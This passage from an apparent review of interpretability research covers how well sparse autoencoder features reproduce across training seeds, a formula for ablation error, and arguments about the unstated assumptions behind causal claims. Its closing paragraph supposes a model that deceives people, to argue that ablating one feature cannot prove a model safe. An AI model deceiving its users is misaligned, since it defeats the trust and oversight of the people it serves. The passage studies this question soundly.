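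The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, and hiding four of them typically damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction less than hiding one stable feature. Automatic descriptions of them were also more likely to mention fragments of words. Together, however, the unstable features' directions covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. A label for one of these features may therefore describe only one of several ways an autoencoder could divide that region.

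Two features can have similar directions and still respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tested whether matching features have the same effect. Li used two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five autoencoders in each of three settings. For each sampled feature, Li found its closest partner in another autoencoder, removed each of the two separately, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. If *δ* is the change from removing the first feature and *δ′* the change from removing its partner, the error is

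Σ|*δ′* − *δ*|² / Σ|*δ*|².

A pair passed if this value was at most .25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

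No pair passed when the second autoencoder had fixed random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners. The matches therefore reflect something real about the networks, even in the first setting.

The last column suggests that some features are much more dependable than others. If every feature had the same chance of passing with each partner, only 3 per cent of the SigLIP features would have passed with all four (0.41⁴), but 33 per cent did. A researcher could therefore train several autoencoders and keep the features whose effects reappear.

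Comparing directions is not enough to find them. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with high similarity, both in direction and in what they were tuned to detect, still failed. Li shows that the error in what two features add to the edited layer is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the cosine similarity of their directions, *ρ* is the similarity of their patterns of activation, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. With *r* = 1, *c* = .96 and *ρ* = .90, the error is about .27, which is already above Li's limit. This calculation predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for about 99 per cent of pairs, although Li added it after seeing the main results.

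Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features. This raised the number of successes in the third setting only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. So even if unstable features cover the same region in every run, as they did in GPT-2, that may not be enough to reproduce the effect of removing one of them.

Li also wanted to know whether features that passed would keep their labels, but the available annotations covered too few features to tell. The study did not include language models either. Until someone tests this, it is safer to treat an autoencoder feature's label as a description of a feature from one training run than as a discovery about the model.

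### What an experiment assumes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of interpretability as a natural science whose objects are mathematical. Researchers propose falsifiable causal explanations and then try to refute them, and they can intervene at any point in the network. An explanation must give the right outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the network's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that, by this standard, each model has one ideal explanation.

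They don't claim that having complete access to a network is the same as understanding it. They see features as unseen things that researchers have to propose, like subatomic particles. The whole project also depends on the unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

Their standard would probably exclude many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, which only had to sort activations into "on" and "off". But it might also exclude most explanations simple enough for a person to follow.

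Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object that an experiment supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which researchers seldom state. Work on sparse autoencoders usually assumes that the features are the model's own building blocks and not one of many equally good sets, that they cannot be divided further, that each stands for one thing, and that none are missing. Removing a feature can show that it has an effect without testing any of these assumptions, a point Lin and Liu summarise as "validation is not identification". They want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were wrong.

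None of the ten interpretability papers examined as evidence of the problem had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and five treated a good score as support for such a claim without saying what else had to be true. A larger check of 30 papers also found no such sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa = .26). The argument doesn't depend on these counts, and the differences between seeds show that at least the assumption about building blocks is often doubtful.

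One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to steer a model towards shorter answers can use any feature that works, without knowing whether another autoencoder would have found it.

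The assumptions matter more when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Suppose that removing a feature stops a model from deceiving anyone in any test. We can conclude that the model can no longer deceive people only if it has no other way to deceive them in situations the tests left out. That is an assumption about the whole network, and even an accurate label for the removed feature can't establish it.
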